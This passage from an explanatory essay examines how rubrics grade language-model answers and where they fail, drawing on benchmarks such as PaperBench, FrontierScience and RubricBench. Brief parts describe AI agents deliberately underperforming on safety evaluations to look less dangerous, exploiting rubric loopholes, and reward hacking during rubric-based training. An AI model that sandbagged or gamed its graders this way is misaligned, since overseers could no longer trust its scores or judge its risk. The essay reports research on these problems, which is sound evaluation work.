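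An agent that used the rewards without sorting them into bins would fail the leaf, even if the program learned faster. This is fair as a test of replication, since the task was to rebuild the paper's experiment, but it is a limitation when people read the score as a measure of research ability.

RECLAIM allows more freedom. Its judge checks whether the agent really ran the experiment and came close to the published number, and a new way of reproducing the result can score as high as the paper's own method. But improving on the published result doesn't raise the score.

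In FrontierCS 2, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in December 2026, agents must do better than the original paper, whereas in PaperBench replicating the paper earns the highest possible score. The researchers took 48 computer science papers with working code and deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). The agent has five hours to write a replacement that performs better than the deleted code on the paper's own test cases. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. This approach works when a computer can measure which program is better, but many of the findings in PaperBench's papers are claims about cause and effect, which can't be ranked by performance.

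### How much to leave to the judge

In an appendix on the future of AI evaluation, Starace and colleagues describe rubrics as a way to make a complicated, loosely defined task gradable. Dividing the task into leaves makes the complexity manageable, and the paper's author decides what is important. Starace and colleagues also see several weaknesses in their own trees. The order of the branches roughly reflects that some requirements depend on earlier ones, but the tree doesn't record which. One early failure can therefore make an agent fail many later leaves, with no sign that those failures share a cause.

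Writing the rubrics also takes a lot of expert time. The developers tried using models such as o1, which summarised papers well but couldn't produce a reliable rubric on their own. A person then had to review hundreds of generated leaves, which was also difficult. More recently, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) reported automatically generated rubrics for replication whose scores agree with human assessments.

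The appendix also warns that agents might find loopholes in the rubrics or deliberately score below their ability. OpenAI uses PaperBench to assess whether its models could speed up AI research enough to be dangerous, so a deliberately low score could make a model look safer than it is. A more careful rubric wouldn't prevent deliberate underperformance, because the judge can grade only the work the agent hands in.

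A rubric needs fewer leaves when the judge is more reliable. In an early experiment on one attempt, the developers cut off the tree below its third level and had the judge give each remaining branch a score between 0 and 1. Grading cost a tenth as much, and the score was close to the one from the full tree, although the method worked badly in some other cases. With fewer leaves, the judge makes more of the decisions that the paper's author would otherwise make. A judge that only has to decide whether the agent has implemented the reward method well could give full marks to an agent that used something other than 32 bins, whether it was better or worse.

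## Can a rubric recognise an answer better than its author's?

PaperBench's rubrics can't reward a method that improves on the paper's, yet models outscored physicians on the rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench Professional. The second result suggests that a rubric frees a benchmark from the limits of the people who wrote it. There is an argument that it only moves the ceiling higher:

1. A rubric is a finite list of criteria.
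2. Its author can list only what they know to want.
3. Merit outside the list earns no points.
4. So above some level of skill, the score stops rising with quality.

The argument is older than language models. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, made a version of it about essays, designs and other university coursework that has no single best form. He argued that marking such work against preset criteria often misses special characteristics that a marker would notice when judging the work as a whole. Even if markers never made a mistake, the two methods would often give the same work different grades. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, apply the same idea to creative writing. A rubric's author chooses the dimensions of quality beforehand, and a good story may succeed on one that nobody anticipated.

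### A finite list

The first premise is true, but a finite list can still cover an unlimited number of answers. For example, the single criterion "Returns the median of any non-empty list of numbers" applies to every program anyone could write. A list falls short when quality depends on something it leaves out, or on how the listed qualities combine. Zou and Xu stress the second problem. In fiction, a character's psychology shapes the plot and the plot shapes the tone, so adding up separate marks for each doesn't measure how well they fit together.

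Suppose a patient needs either drug A or drug B, but taking both is dangerous. The rubric has one criterion for recommending A and another for recommending B.

| The reply recommends | Recommends A | Recommends B | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both drugs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four replies are equally common, no choice of weights produces a score that correlates with quality. With positive weights, the dangerous reply gets the highest score.

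Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that every fixed rubric has a blind spot of this kind. Let c₁, …, cₙ be any finite set of criteria, each of which assigns a number to every pair of question and answer. Then there is some standard of quality R, which differs between answers, such that for all weights α₁, …, αₙ and any constant β

correlation(R, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β) = 0

and

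minimum of E[(R − α₁c₁ − … − αₙcₙ − β)²] = Var(R)

E is the average over all question–answer pairs, and Var(R) is the variance of R. The second line means that predicting quality from the rubric works no better than guessing the average quality every time.

The proof is geometric. Subtracting each criterion's average turns it into a direction in the space of all possible scoring functions. The n criteria span at most n dimensions of that space. If the space has more than n dimensions, it contains at least one direction, R, at right angles to all the criteria, which means that R has zero correlation with each of them.

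The proof works only if there are more possible answers than criteria. If we added the criterion "recommends exactly one of the two drugs" to the drug example, every standard for judging those four replies would correlate with at least one of the three criteria. Real questions have so many possible answers that this condition is easy to meet.

We can still conclude little about any particular task from the theorem. In the proof, the criteria come first and the standard, R, is chosen so that they cannot capture it, whereas a benchmark author starts with a standard and picks criteria to fit it. R may be a standard nobody cares about, such as one close to whether the answer has an even number of letters. The theorem also covers only weighted sums. A rule that gives full marks for meeting exactly one of the two drug criteria would work perfectly, and FrontierCode's blockers already depart from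 a simple sum.

Gupta and colleagues use the theorem to argue for new criteria for each question instead of one list for all questions. HealthBench and PaperBench already work that way. But a rubric for a single question is also a finite list, so the same proof applies to the answers to that question. Gupta and colleagues offer only an informal conjecture that new criteria avoid the problem. They also say that their theorems illustrate how fixed criteria can fail but don't refute how well such criteria perform in practice. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues take the result to mean that the probability of a fixed rubric matching the true standard approaches zero as tasks become more diverse, but the proof contains no such probability.

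### Asking for what one cannot produce

The second premise is the weakest, because an author can often state what a good answer must do without being able to produce one. Fermat could state his theorem, and anyone can ask for a drug that prevents migraines without side effects. An author who writes down a goal like this has described answers far better than their own. Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, which helps, but being able to state a criterion doesn't mean being able to check it. An engineer can ask for a bridge that lasts 200 years, but nobody will be able to confirm for a long time that a design meets that criterion.

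Sadler makes an exception for tasks of this kind, which he finds mostly in technological fields. A teacher might ask students to design their own method for solving a class of problems, then judge whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. If nothing else about the method matters, these three criteria fully define quality for the task, and a student who invents a faster method than the teacher's can get a higher mark than the teacher would.

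His argument is stronger for essays. A marker who judges an essay as a whole forms a view first and works out the reasons afterwards. They may be unable to write down something they want from an essay until they have read one that has it.

Rubric authors can also learn criteria from better answers. In *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares the two highest-scoring answers to a question and adds criteria that distinguish them to the rubric. In one medical case, where two strong answers had tied, the model added a criterion for saying that the patient needs an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did. A physician could revise a rubric in the same way.

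This helps only with the next version of the rubric, because someone must first notice the new idea, as with a new reference answer. But once the rubric includes a criterion for that idea, every later answer that contains it earns credit, whatever its wording.

### Three better answers

A planning task shows which criteria can handle a better answer. A bakery needs a van route for deliveries to 12 shops. The rubric's author has planned a route and writes three criteria, one about the outcome, one about a step in the planning and one about a fact. Three models then do better than the author:

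- The first plans the same route and adds instructions in case the van breaks down.
- The second uses software to compare whole routes and finds a shorter one.
- The third checks the city's notices, discovers that a bridge has reopened and uses it.

| Criterion | Points | Author | More complete plan | Different method | Corrected fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: every shop gets its bread by 8 a.m. | 5 | met | met | met | met |
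| Step: groups the shops by district first | 2 | met | met | not met | met |
| Fact: says that the bridge is closed to vans | 3 | met | met | met | not met |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

None of the three answers scores higher than the author's. The more complete plan ties with it because no criterion mentions breakdowns. The answer that uses a different method fails only the step criterion, and the corrected plan fails only the fact criterion.

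The outcome criterion accepts all three, but that depends on how the grader checks it. If the grader drives the route, the van crosses the bridge and the bread arrives on time. If the grader is a language model that relies on the author's claim about the bridge, it may conclude that the van gets stuck and fail the corrected plan on outcome as well, leaving it with a score of 2 out of 10.

Small changes to the wording would fix most of this. The first criterion could read "Says correctly whether the bridge is open", which lets the grader look it up. The author could drop the step of grouping the shops, unless it has some value of its own. The outcome criterion could award extra points for every ten minutes saved, so that the shorter route scores higher than the author's.

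The more complete plan is harder to reward. The author could add a point for "any other useful advice", but the judge would then decide what is useful, as in grading without a reference. Some unlisted merit may earn points even without such a criterion. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions the halo effect, in which a marker's general impression of a piece of work influences the marks for individual criteria. This would favour the more complete plan, but also one that is merely well written.

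A better objection to the third premise is that merits tend to occur together. An exam with 20 questions can measure knowledge of a whole course because a student who knows more of the course will usually answer more of the 20. Likewise, an answer that mentions breakdowns will probably meet more of the listed criteria than one that doesn't, so the list works as a sample of everything the author might have wanted. But the list can't separate answers that meet the same criteria, as the author's and the first model's do here.

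### Good answers and excellent ones

The fourth premise implies that scores should distinguish less well among strong answers than among weak ones. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their survey. Pass-or-fail criteria can separate poor answers from acceptable ones, but they give little information about the difference between good and excellent answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the questions alone. Using pairs of answers to 1,000 questions, they counted how often the rubric scores favoured the answer that a judge model preferred in a direct comparison. The scores matched the judge's preference in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. After four rounds of refining the rubrics with strong answers, the match rate for the stronger model's pairs rose to 49.2%.

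The 40.3% result isn't worse than guessing, because ties counted as errors and strong answers probably tied more often. Strong answers may also be closer in quality, which would make them harder for any grader to rank. A fairer test would have another grader rank the same pairs.

Yang and colleagues made such a comparison, with practising lawyers as the graders. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection of legal work with rubrics by legal experts. For each task, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate") of qualities such as depth of analysis and handling of ambiguity. The 51 lawyers scored answers with the rubric on some tasks and chose between pairs of answers on others.

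| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer came out ahead (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations make the gap look larger than the individual judgements do. Each correlation is based on a ranking of only three quality levels, which pools many judgements. Lawyers made an average of about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task, so being right two-thirds of the time was usually enough to put the levels in the right order.

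Both answers earned the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria. Full marks for every answer can't explain the rubrics' failure, because total scores were spread over the whole range. The answers seem to have differed in quality mostly in ways the criteria didn't cover. This supports the third premise, and it means a score can stop tracking quality long before it reaches 100%.

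When GPT-5.4 graded with the rubrics, the better answers earned more positive points, but deductions for faults such as irrelevant material cancelled out the gain. Removing the deductions made its scores match the intended order much better but hardly changed the lawyers' scores.

Length bias may explain part of the lawyers' lead over the rubric, which weakens the result as evidence against rubrics. The better answers were usually longer, and people tend to prefer longer answers. Lawyers also judged 300 further pairs in which the normally shorter answer was now the longer one. From these, the researchers estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If all of that was bias, the lawyers would have been right only about 56% of the time without it, close to the rubric's 54.2%. Some of it was probably not bias, because careful legal work often needs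 more words. The people who wrote the rubrics also didn't know that researchers would later define quality by these instructions, so their rubrics may have measured something else that clients value.

Chen and colleagues cite the low correlation as a sign that rubric dimensions can be "structurally disconnected" from what experts recognise as quality. One study with these rubrics can't establish that for rubrics in general. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers. But it also reports that on US exams, a judge that compared answers when given the rubric did no better than one that scored them separately.

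### Ten points for a research problem

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses rubrics on problems where a model might know more than the author. It has two sets of questions. The Olympiad set has short answers that a judge compares with a reference. For the Research set, 45 scientists wrote problems from their own fields in physics, chemistry and biology, each meant to take at least three to five hours. OpenAI published 60 of these problems and kept the rest private.

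Each research problem has a 10-point rubric that covers steps in the reasoning as well as the final answer. The judge, GPT-5, reads the rubric and the whole answer and returns a single total. An answer with at least 7 points counts as a success, and the benchmark score is the share of successes.

Each problem's author also wrote a solution that would earn full credit. A model with a better solution can therefore at best tie with the author, and it may score lower because of the step criteria.

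One published problem is about waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The solution is an infinite sum, but according to the problem, the solver "need only consider" the first two terms. The rubric gives 1 point for using only those two terms. A solver who kept a third term for greater accuracy would still be following the instructions but would lose the point, unless the judge was lenient. Other criteria require particular equations, so a solver who reached the final condition directly by a different route could lose several points.

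The pass mark limits the effect of faults in the rubric, because an answer can lose 3 points to them and still count as a success. But an answer with 7 points counts the same as one with 10, so the score doesn't distinguish a good solution from an excellent one. The score also exaggerates small differences near the pass mark. A model that got 6.5 points on every problem would score 0%, while one that got 7 would score 100%.

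When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set, where it tied with GPT-5. Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a leaderboard with results from May 2026, puts ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro first with 33.4%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 25.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 23.3%. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists only Meta's Muse Spark, with 38.3%. Stronger models released since then may score considerably higher.

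We can't tell from a score of 38% how far models are from being limited by the rubrics, because nobody has measured how human scientists score and the highest realistic score is unknown. Wang and colleagues expect the Research set to have a lower ceiling than the Olympiad set because its grading is noisier. They also discarded or changed problems on which OpenAI's models scored well. As with the physics benchmarks, this selection tends to keep problems whose grading is at fault. At least two other experts reviewed each problem, which should have removed some of these. An audit of the failed answers would show how many remain.

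### When the weights are wrong

A rubric can list everything that matters and still rank answers wrongly. If the bakery's rubric gave 5 points for grouping the shops and 2 for delivering on time, a late route that followed the author's method would score 8, and the software's shorter route would score 5.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, include bad weighting in a taxonomy of nine ways a rubric can fail:

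| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Graders can read the wording differently |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader has no sound basis for checking the criterion |
| Non-atomicity | One criterion contains several requirements |
| Missing criteria | The rubric leaves out something important |
| Misalignment | A criterion doesn't fit the purpose of the task |
| Rigidity | A criterion rejects other valid approaches |
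| Redundancy | Several criteria reward the same thing |
| Hackability | An answer can meet the criterion without doing the work |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Less important criteria carry too many points |

The more complete delivery plan lost its advantage because the rubric was missing criteria, and the answer that used a different method lost 2 points because the rubric was too rigid. The taxonomy has no type for a false criterion, like the one about the bridge.

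To test whether software could detect these failures, the researchers took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from GDPval and half from Terminal-Bench, and made 720 deliberately damaged variants. They computed 17 measures of each rubric, such as how relevant its criteria were and how much they overlapped. A simple statistical classifier used these measures to identify which of eight failures a rubric had, and was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the failure directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised an undamaged rubric only 18% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier because it used the change between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude was given only the rubric to be checked, as an author checking a new rubric would be.

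The researchers studied the weights separately, in the original rubrics. Five panel members voted on whether each criterion was essential to its task. If n of the five voted yes, the criterion's rating was

rating = (n − 2.5) / 2.5

which runs from −1 for no votes to 1 for five. They then checked whether criteria with higher ratings also carried more points. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion had the same rating, so there was nothing to compare. In 10 of the other 48, the correlation was negative, which means that the experts tended to give more points to criteria that the panel considered less essential. The average correlation was only 0.195.

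On average, an answer could also fail one criterion that most of the panel called essential and keep 95% of its score. This figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the calculation picks the essential criterion with the fewest points. Any rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria, at least one of them essential, would also give 95%.

The panel consisted of five personas that GPT-5.5 invented for each task. For a task on emergency heart care, they included an ambulance service's medical director, a paramedic and a cardiologist, each described in one line. All five were the same kind of language model playing different roles, so they could easily share a mistake about what matters in the job. So the finding is only that human experts and GPT-5.5 tended to rank the criteria in opposite orders in 10 of 48 cases, and some of those negative correlations may be close to zero. The experts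 may have had good reasons, such as giving more points to the parts of the job that people most often get wrong. To find out who was right, someone would have to ask working paramedics and cardiologists to rank the same criteria.

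## Rubrics written by language models

Many developers now have a language model write the whole rubric, mainly to save money and time. HealthBench took 262 physicians and each PaperBench rubric took several weeks, while a model can draft a rubric in a single call. Models can also write more rubrics than any panel of experts could. *GenRubric* (2026), a model trained to write rubrics, started its training on 180,000 examples from an automatically generated collection, and its developers made 27,000 more.

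Developers also hope that better models will write better rubrics. If a rubric can reward only what its author knows to look for, a model that has read more medicine than any physician might list requirements that no physician would think of. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works with any language model, so its rubrics should improve as models do.

### From a draft to a finished rubric

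In the simplest method, a developer gives a model the task and asks for criteria with points. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tried this in *RubricRAG* on HealthBench conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. In one conversation, a user in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric fits her situation closely. For example, it deducts 10 points for suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. The model's ten criteria are mostly general points about urgency and transfer to a hospital.

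Half of the criteria also have the wrong sign. The model gave −4 points to "Does not downplay the urgency of complications", so a reply loses points for getting this right. If the rubric is applied literally, a reply that meets all ten criteria would gain 17 points, lose 17 and score zero. The mistake was probably common, since physician-written replies to 300 conversations averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

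When Dhole and Agichtein showed the model 20 human-written rubrics for similar conversations as examples, the average rose to 0.408. The rank correlation between scores under the model's rubrics and scores under the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. This method works only where experts have already written rubrics for similar tasks.

Other methods test the draft on sample answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two faults that such tests can expose: a rubric may omit an essential criterion, so that a factual error goes unchecked, or word a criterion so loosely that a wrong answer meets it. Rubricon uses sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. In the study, these were GPT-5.1, which also wrote the rubrics, and Llama 3.1 8B. The method has three steps:

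1. **Draft.** The model writes five rubrics, and the software keeps the one whose criteria best separate the strong model's answers from the weak model's.
2. **Add.** The model takes useful criteria from the other four drafts and checks that the rubric covers every explicit request in the task. It then writes some deliberately bad answers and one meant to meet every criterion. A reviewer model that can't see the rubric looks for faults and omissions in them, which become new criteria.
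3. **Prune.** The software removes criteria that favour the weak model, along with any that an evasive or weak answer could meet.

To decide which model a criterion favours, the software calculates

edge = share of strong-model answers that meet it − share of weak-model answers that meet it

If four of five strong answers and one of three weak ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. A criterion that every answer meets has an edge of 0 and doesn't distinguish strong answers from weak ones, so the software ignores it when searching the spare drafts. The software deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10.

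In one HealthBench conversation, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat and trouble breathing. The model added a criterion against stating with certainty that this is anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stated it with certainty, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had written that it "could be" anaphylaxis. The additions put Gemini's reply ahead, although Claude's scores higher on the physicians' rubric. Pruning removed this criterion and six others, which restored the physicians' order. Across eight replies, the rank correlation with the physicians' scores was 0.61 for the draft rubric, 0.42 after the additions and 0.93 after pruning.

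The rule worked here, but it depends on the assumption that whatever the strong model does more often is better. If GPT-5.1 tended to leave out a warning that Llama usually gave, a criterion requiring the warning would have a negative edge, and the software would delete it however important the warning was.

### A judge with its own rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) measures how much worse a judge performs when it writes its own criteria. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had marked the better answer. The researchers kept only difficult pairs. In some, the request has unstated requirements. In others, the worse answer looks better, for instance because it is at least 1.5 times as long. On a third group, judge models had made at least two reasoning errors.

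Two experts then independently wrote a rubric for each request without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, usually into four to six yes-or-no criteria. Each judge chose between the answers under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
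|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro judged about 36 more pairs correctly when it wrote a rubric first, and a further 250 or so when it used a human-written rubric instead. GPT-4o mini is a much weaker model, but with human rubrics it did better than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own. The judges could evidently check the right criteria once someone had listed them.

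More computation didn't help the models find those criteria. When the researchers raised the number of rubrics sampled from 4 to 32, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics made almost no difference. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

In one example, a user asks for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to the format used by MongoDB, and wants it to "handle all the cases", which no short program can do. The human rubric requires an answer to admit this, state which queries it supports and provide code for those. The model's rubric omits this and instead requires a particular software library, a particular way of organising the code and coverage of "all the cases". Under the model's rubric, an answer that claims to handle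 everything but converts only some queries beats one that admits its limits and offers working code for a subset, which fails for being incomplete.

### How much of the gap is taste?

The selection of pairs exaggerates the gap because it favored pairs that mislead judges. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right less than 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers did not similarly filter for pairs that mislead people with human rubrics. On ordinary requests, the gap between a model's own rubric and a human one would probably be smaller.

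Simple model-written rubrics also did harm on JudgeBench, another test of judges, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% in an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite.

*RubricBench* also treats the answer people preferred as the right one, which gives human rubric writers an advantage. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric favours an answer that asks for the rate over one that assumes 3% and calculates a total, though a user who wanted a rough figure might prefer the second. In the safety category, where some human rubrics require the model to refuse, Gemini 3 Flash judged 25.3% of pairs correctly with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. A model can't always tell from a request alone whether the annotators would want it refused.

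*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test because a model wrote its criteria after being shown human preferences. The researchers started with about 36,600 pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one, and asked the model for a criterion that would tell the two apart. Their software learned a weight for each criterion, then looked for new criteria using the pairs it still ranked wrongly, or correctly but by a small margin. For a new request, it picks six criteria from this collection without using the answers.

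With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, these criteria gave 82.8% accuracy on *RubricBench*, compared with 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics and 83.1% for human rubrics. GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, got 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with its own. So a model can write criteria nearly as useful as the experts' if it has examples of what people prefer, and the models' own rubrics did worse because they lacked that knowledge.

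Some of them are sound standards, such as admitting that a task is impossible, and others may be the habits of one group of annotators, but the result doesn't show which are which. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of *RubricBench*'s pairs. Sun and colleagues removed examples with overlapping text, but the annotators of the two sets could still have had similar tastes.

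### Correct criteria, wrong verdicts

Even with human rubrics, judges reach only about 85% accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that even when the criteria are right, a judge sometimes treats an essential requirement as one consideration among several. In one programming task, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The judge noted that one answer didn't provide one, but chose that answer for its better explanation.

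In another case, the rubric required a real NFL quarterback and screenplay format. The judge found that neither answer met the quarterback requirement, and chose between them by counting how many criteria each had met. For the SQL request, a judge favoured an answer mainly because it compiled, even though the part meant to convert the queries contained only comments.

A fourth case is less clearly the judge's fault. Two answers about drinking enough water both met every criterion, so the rubric could not separate them, and the judge invented another criterion to choose between them.

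In a small test on 100 pairs with human-written rubrics, human graders were right 92% of the time and the judge, Gemini, 83%. This suggests that about half of Gemini's errors came from applying the criteria badly, and the rest from pairs that people also found difficult. With rubrics that Gemini had written, people were right only 61% of the time and Gemini 54%, so better grading can't make up for a rubric with the wrong criteria.

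### Edits that make answers worse, and edits that improve them

Rubrics can be used to choose between two answers, but developers also use them to see whether a model is getting better. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested this second use in October, in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They had Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each write rubrics for 105 HealthBench conversations, none from the Hard set. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, wrote the replies.

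GPT-5.6-Terra then edited each reply, changing as little as possible, so that it met every criterion in one rubric or failed every one. A judge graded the edited reply with the other rubric. The researchers measured

transfer = net number of criteria that changed in the other rubric / number that could have changed

Suppose a reply meets six of the physicians' ten criteria. After an edit to meet all the model's criteria, it meets seven of the physicians' criteria. The reply now meets one of the four criteria it had missed, so the transfer is 25%.

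| Edit to the reply | Effect under the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail every model-written criterion | Loses 55–70% of the physicians' criteria it had met |
| Fail every physician-written criterion | Loses 40–65% of the model's criteria it had met |
| Meet every model-written criterion | Gains 11% of the unmet physicians' criteria with Opus 5's rubrics, and no reliable amount with the others |
| Meet every physician-written criterion | Gains reliably only under Qwen's rubrics, which did not differ clearly from the other two |

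Part of this contrast comes from length. To fail every criterion, GPT-5.6-Terra cut the replies to between 42% and 62% of their original length, and deleting that much text would lower the score on almost any rubric. The researchers also edited replies for one criterion at a time, and the contrast remained even though edits meant to fail a criterion shortened replies by only 8% on average. Reversing a model-written criterion that the reply had already met had no effect on the physicians' rubric in about half of cases (47–57%), compared with 82–87% for criteria the reply had not met. The same pattern appeared in replies by most other models, but not in those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

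A likely explanation is that physicians and models agree on the basics. GPT-5.6-Terra's replies met most of those, so the unmet criteria were more often ones that only one author had thought of. Similarity ratings support this. On a 0 to 9 scale of resemblance to the closest physician-written criterion, the model-written criteria that replies had met scored about 4.5, and the unmet ones about 3.5.

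This is a problem when measuring strong models. Two strong models will both meet the basic criteria, so the difference between their scores comes from the other criteria, where the model's rubric and the physicians' overlap least. A developer could use a model-written rubric to notice that an update had made the replies much worse, but a rise of a few points on the same rubric would be poor evidence of better medical advice.

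Skalnes and colleagues treat the physicians' rubric as the standard, but the results don't show which rubric is better. Meeting the physicians' criteria also did little to raise scores under the models' rubrics. If Opus 5 had listed something valuable that the physicians forgot, adding it to a reply would not raise the score under the physicians' rubric, and neither would adding something useless. Physicians could tell these cases apart by comparing the original and edited replies directly.

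### Rubrics for future models

Rubricon's developers want their rubrics to stay informative as models improve, a quality they call headroom. To create headroom, Rubricon writes an answer intended to meet every criterion, and a reviewer looks for anything still missing. If the reviewer finds something, the rubric gains a criterion that a future model might be the first to meet.

Tkachenko and colleagues compared scores from the finished rubrics with scores from expert rubrics on four benchmarks covering health, finance, law, physics, consulting and everyday consumer tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.364 for the chosen draft and 0.428 after two rounds of adding and pruning criteria. The best competing method reached 0.393. Revision didn't help in *RubricBench*'s experiments, probably because Rubricon checks its criteria against real answers instead of only asking the model to reconsider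 them. Rubricon's rubrics picked the preferred answer in 59.8% of *RubricBench*'s pairs, excluding the roughly half in which the two answers' scores were close.

GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics, and some of the graded answers came from newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. This is a modest test of whether the rubrics leave room to score better answers. Tkachenko and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the rubrics will still distinguish good answers from better ones as models improve beyond those they tested. They did not test Claude Opus 5, which Skalnes and colleagues used in the same month.

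A related experiment suggests that benchmarks built by an AI agent don't always leave strong models room to improve. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent from Meta build ten-task benchmarks, including the grading criteria. When the agent worked without human direction, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark. When a person specified in detail what to test and supplied source material, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 on one benchmark and 84.4 on another. The agent made only one undirected run, and the scores reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the criteria.

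The usual way of evaluating model-written rubrics treats the expert rubric as a reference answer, so a model can't get a better score by writing a better rubric. If it adds a sound criterion that the experts missed, its scores move away from theirs and the correlation falls. *RubricBench* similarly counts every model-written criterion that matches no human one as a "hallucination". Depending on the method, between 54% and 76% of model-written criteria fell into this group. Many were probably irrelevant, but the measure would also count a real improvement on the experts' list as a hallucination.

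### When a model author raises the limit

The evidence suggests that language models write better rubrics when they have something to work from besides the request. The agent that wrote the lung-cancer criteria for GAPS had a clinical guideline, Sun and colleagues' model had human preferences, and Dhole and Agichtein's had rubrics for similar questions. A model can also go through more such material than a busy expert would. If the material is sound, the resulting rubric can be better than one the expert would have written alone.

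Using a stronger model to write the rubric may also help. Claude Opus 5 was the only one of the three models whose criteria reliably led to better scores under the physicians' rubrics, although the 11% gain was small.

A model that writes the criteria from the request alone and then applies them can miss the same problem twice. If it doesn't write a criterion about whether a program can handle every SQL query, the rubric won't prompt it to check this when grading. The problem is worse if the same model, or a closely related one, also wrote the answer, because the answer may leave out exactly what the rubric leaves out. Judges overrate their own answers even when someone else chose the criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that Google's Gemma-4B overrated its own replies on HealthBench by nearly 11 points.

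Comparing rubrics written by models from different companies should expose some omissions. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that rubrics from one model tend to be consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. A developer could have two models write rubrics for the same task and ask an expert to look at the differences. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the output, which takes far less time than writing a rubric from scratch. But it is easier for a reviewer to remove a bad criterion than to add one that both models missed, because the reviewer has to think of the missing one unprompted.

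## What happens when models are trained on rubrics

When a rubric's author and reviewer both overlook a missing criterion, the omission does more harm if developers also train a model on the rubric, because training pushes the model towards whatever the rubric contains. The model may then score higher on any benchmark with similar criteria, even if it never saw that benchmark's criteria in training. The higher score could mean that its answers are better, or only that it has learned to meet the criteria that rubrics usually contain. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's training score rises but the quality it is meant to measure doesn't.

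The training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge checks each one against the prompt's rubric. The training program then adjusts the model to make the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

reward = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks it met and 0 if not.

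### A weak judge and a strong one

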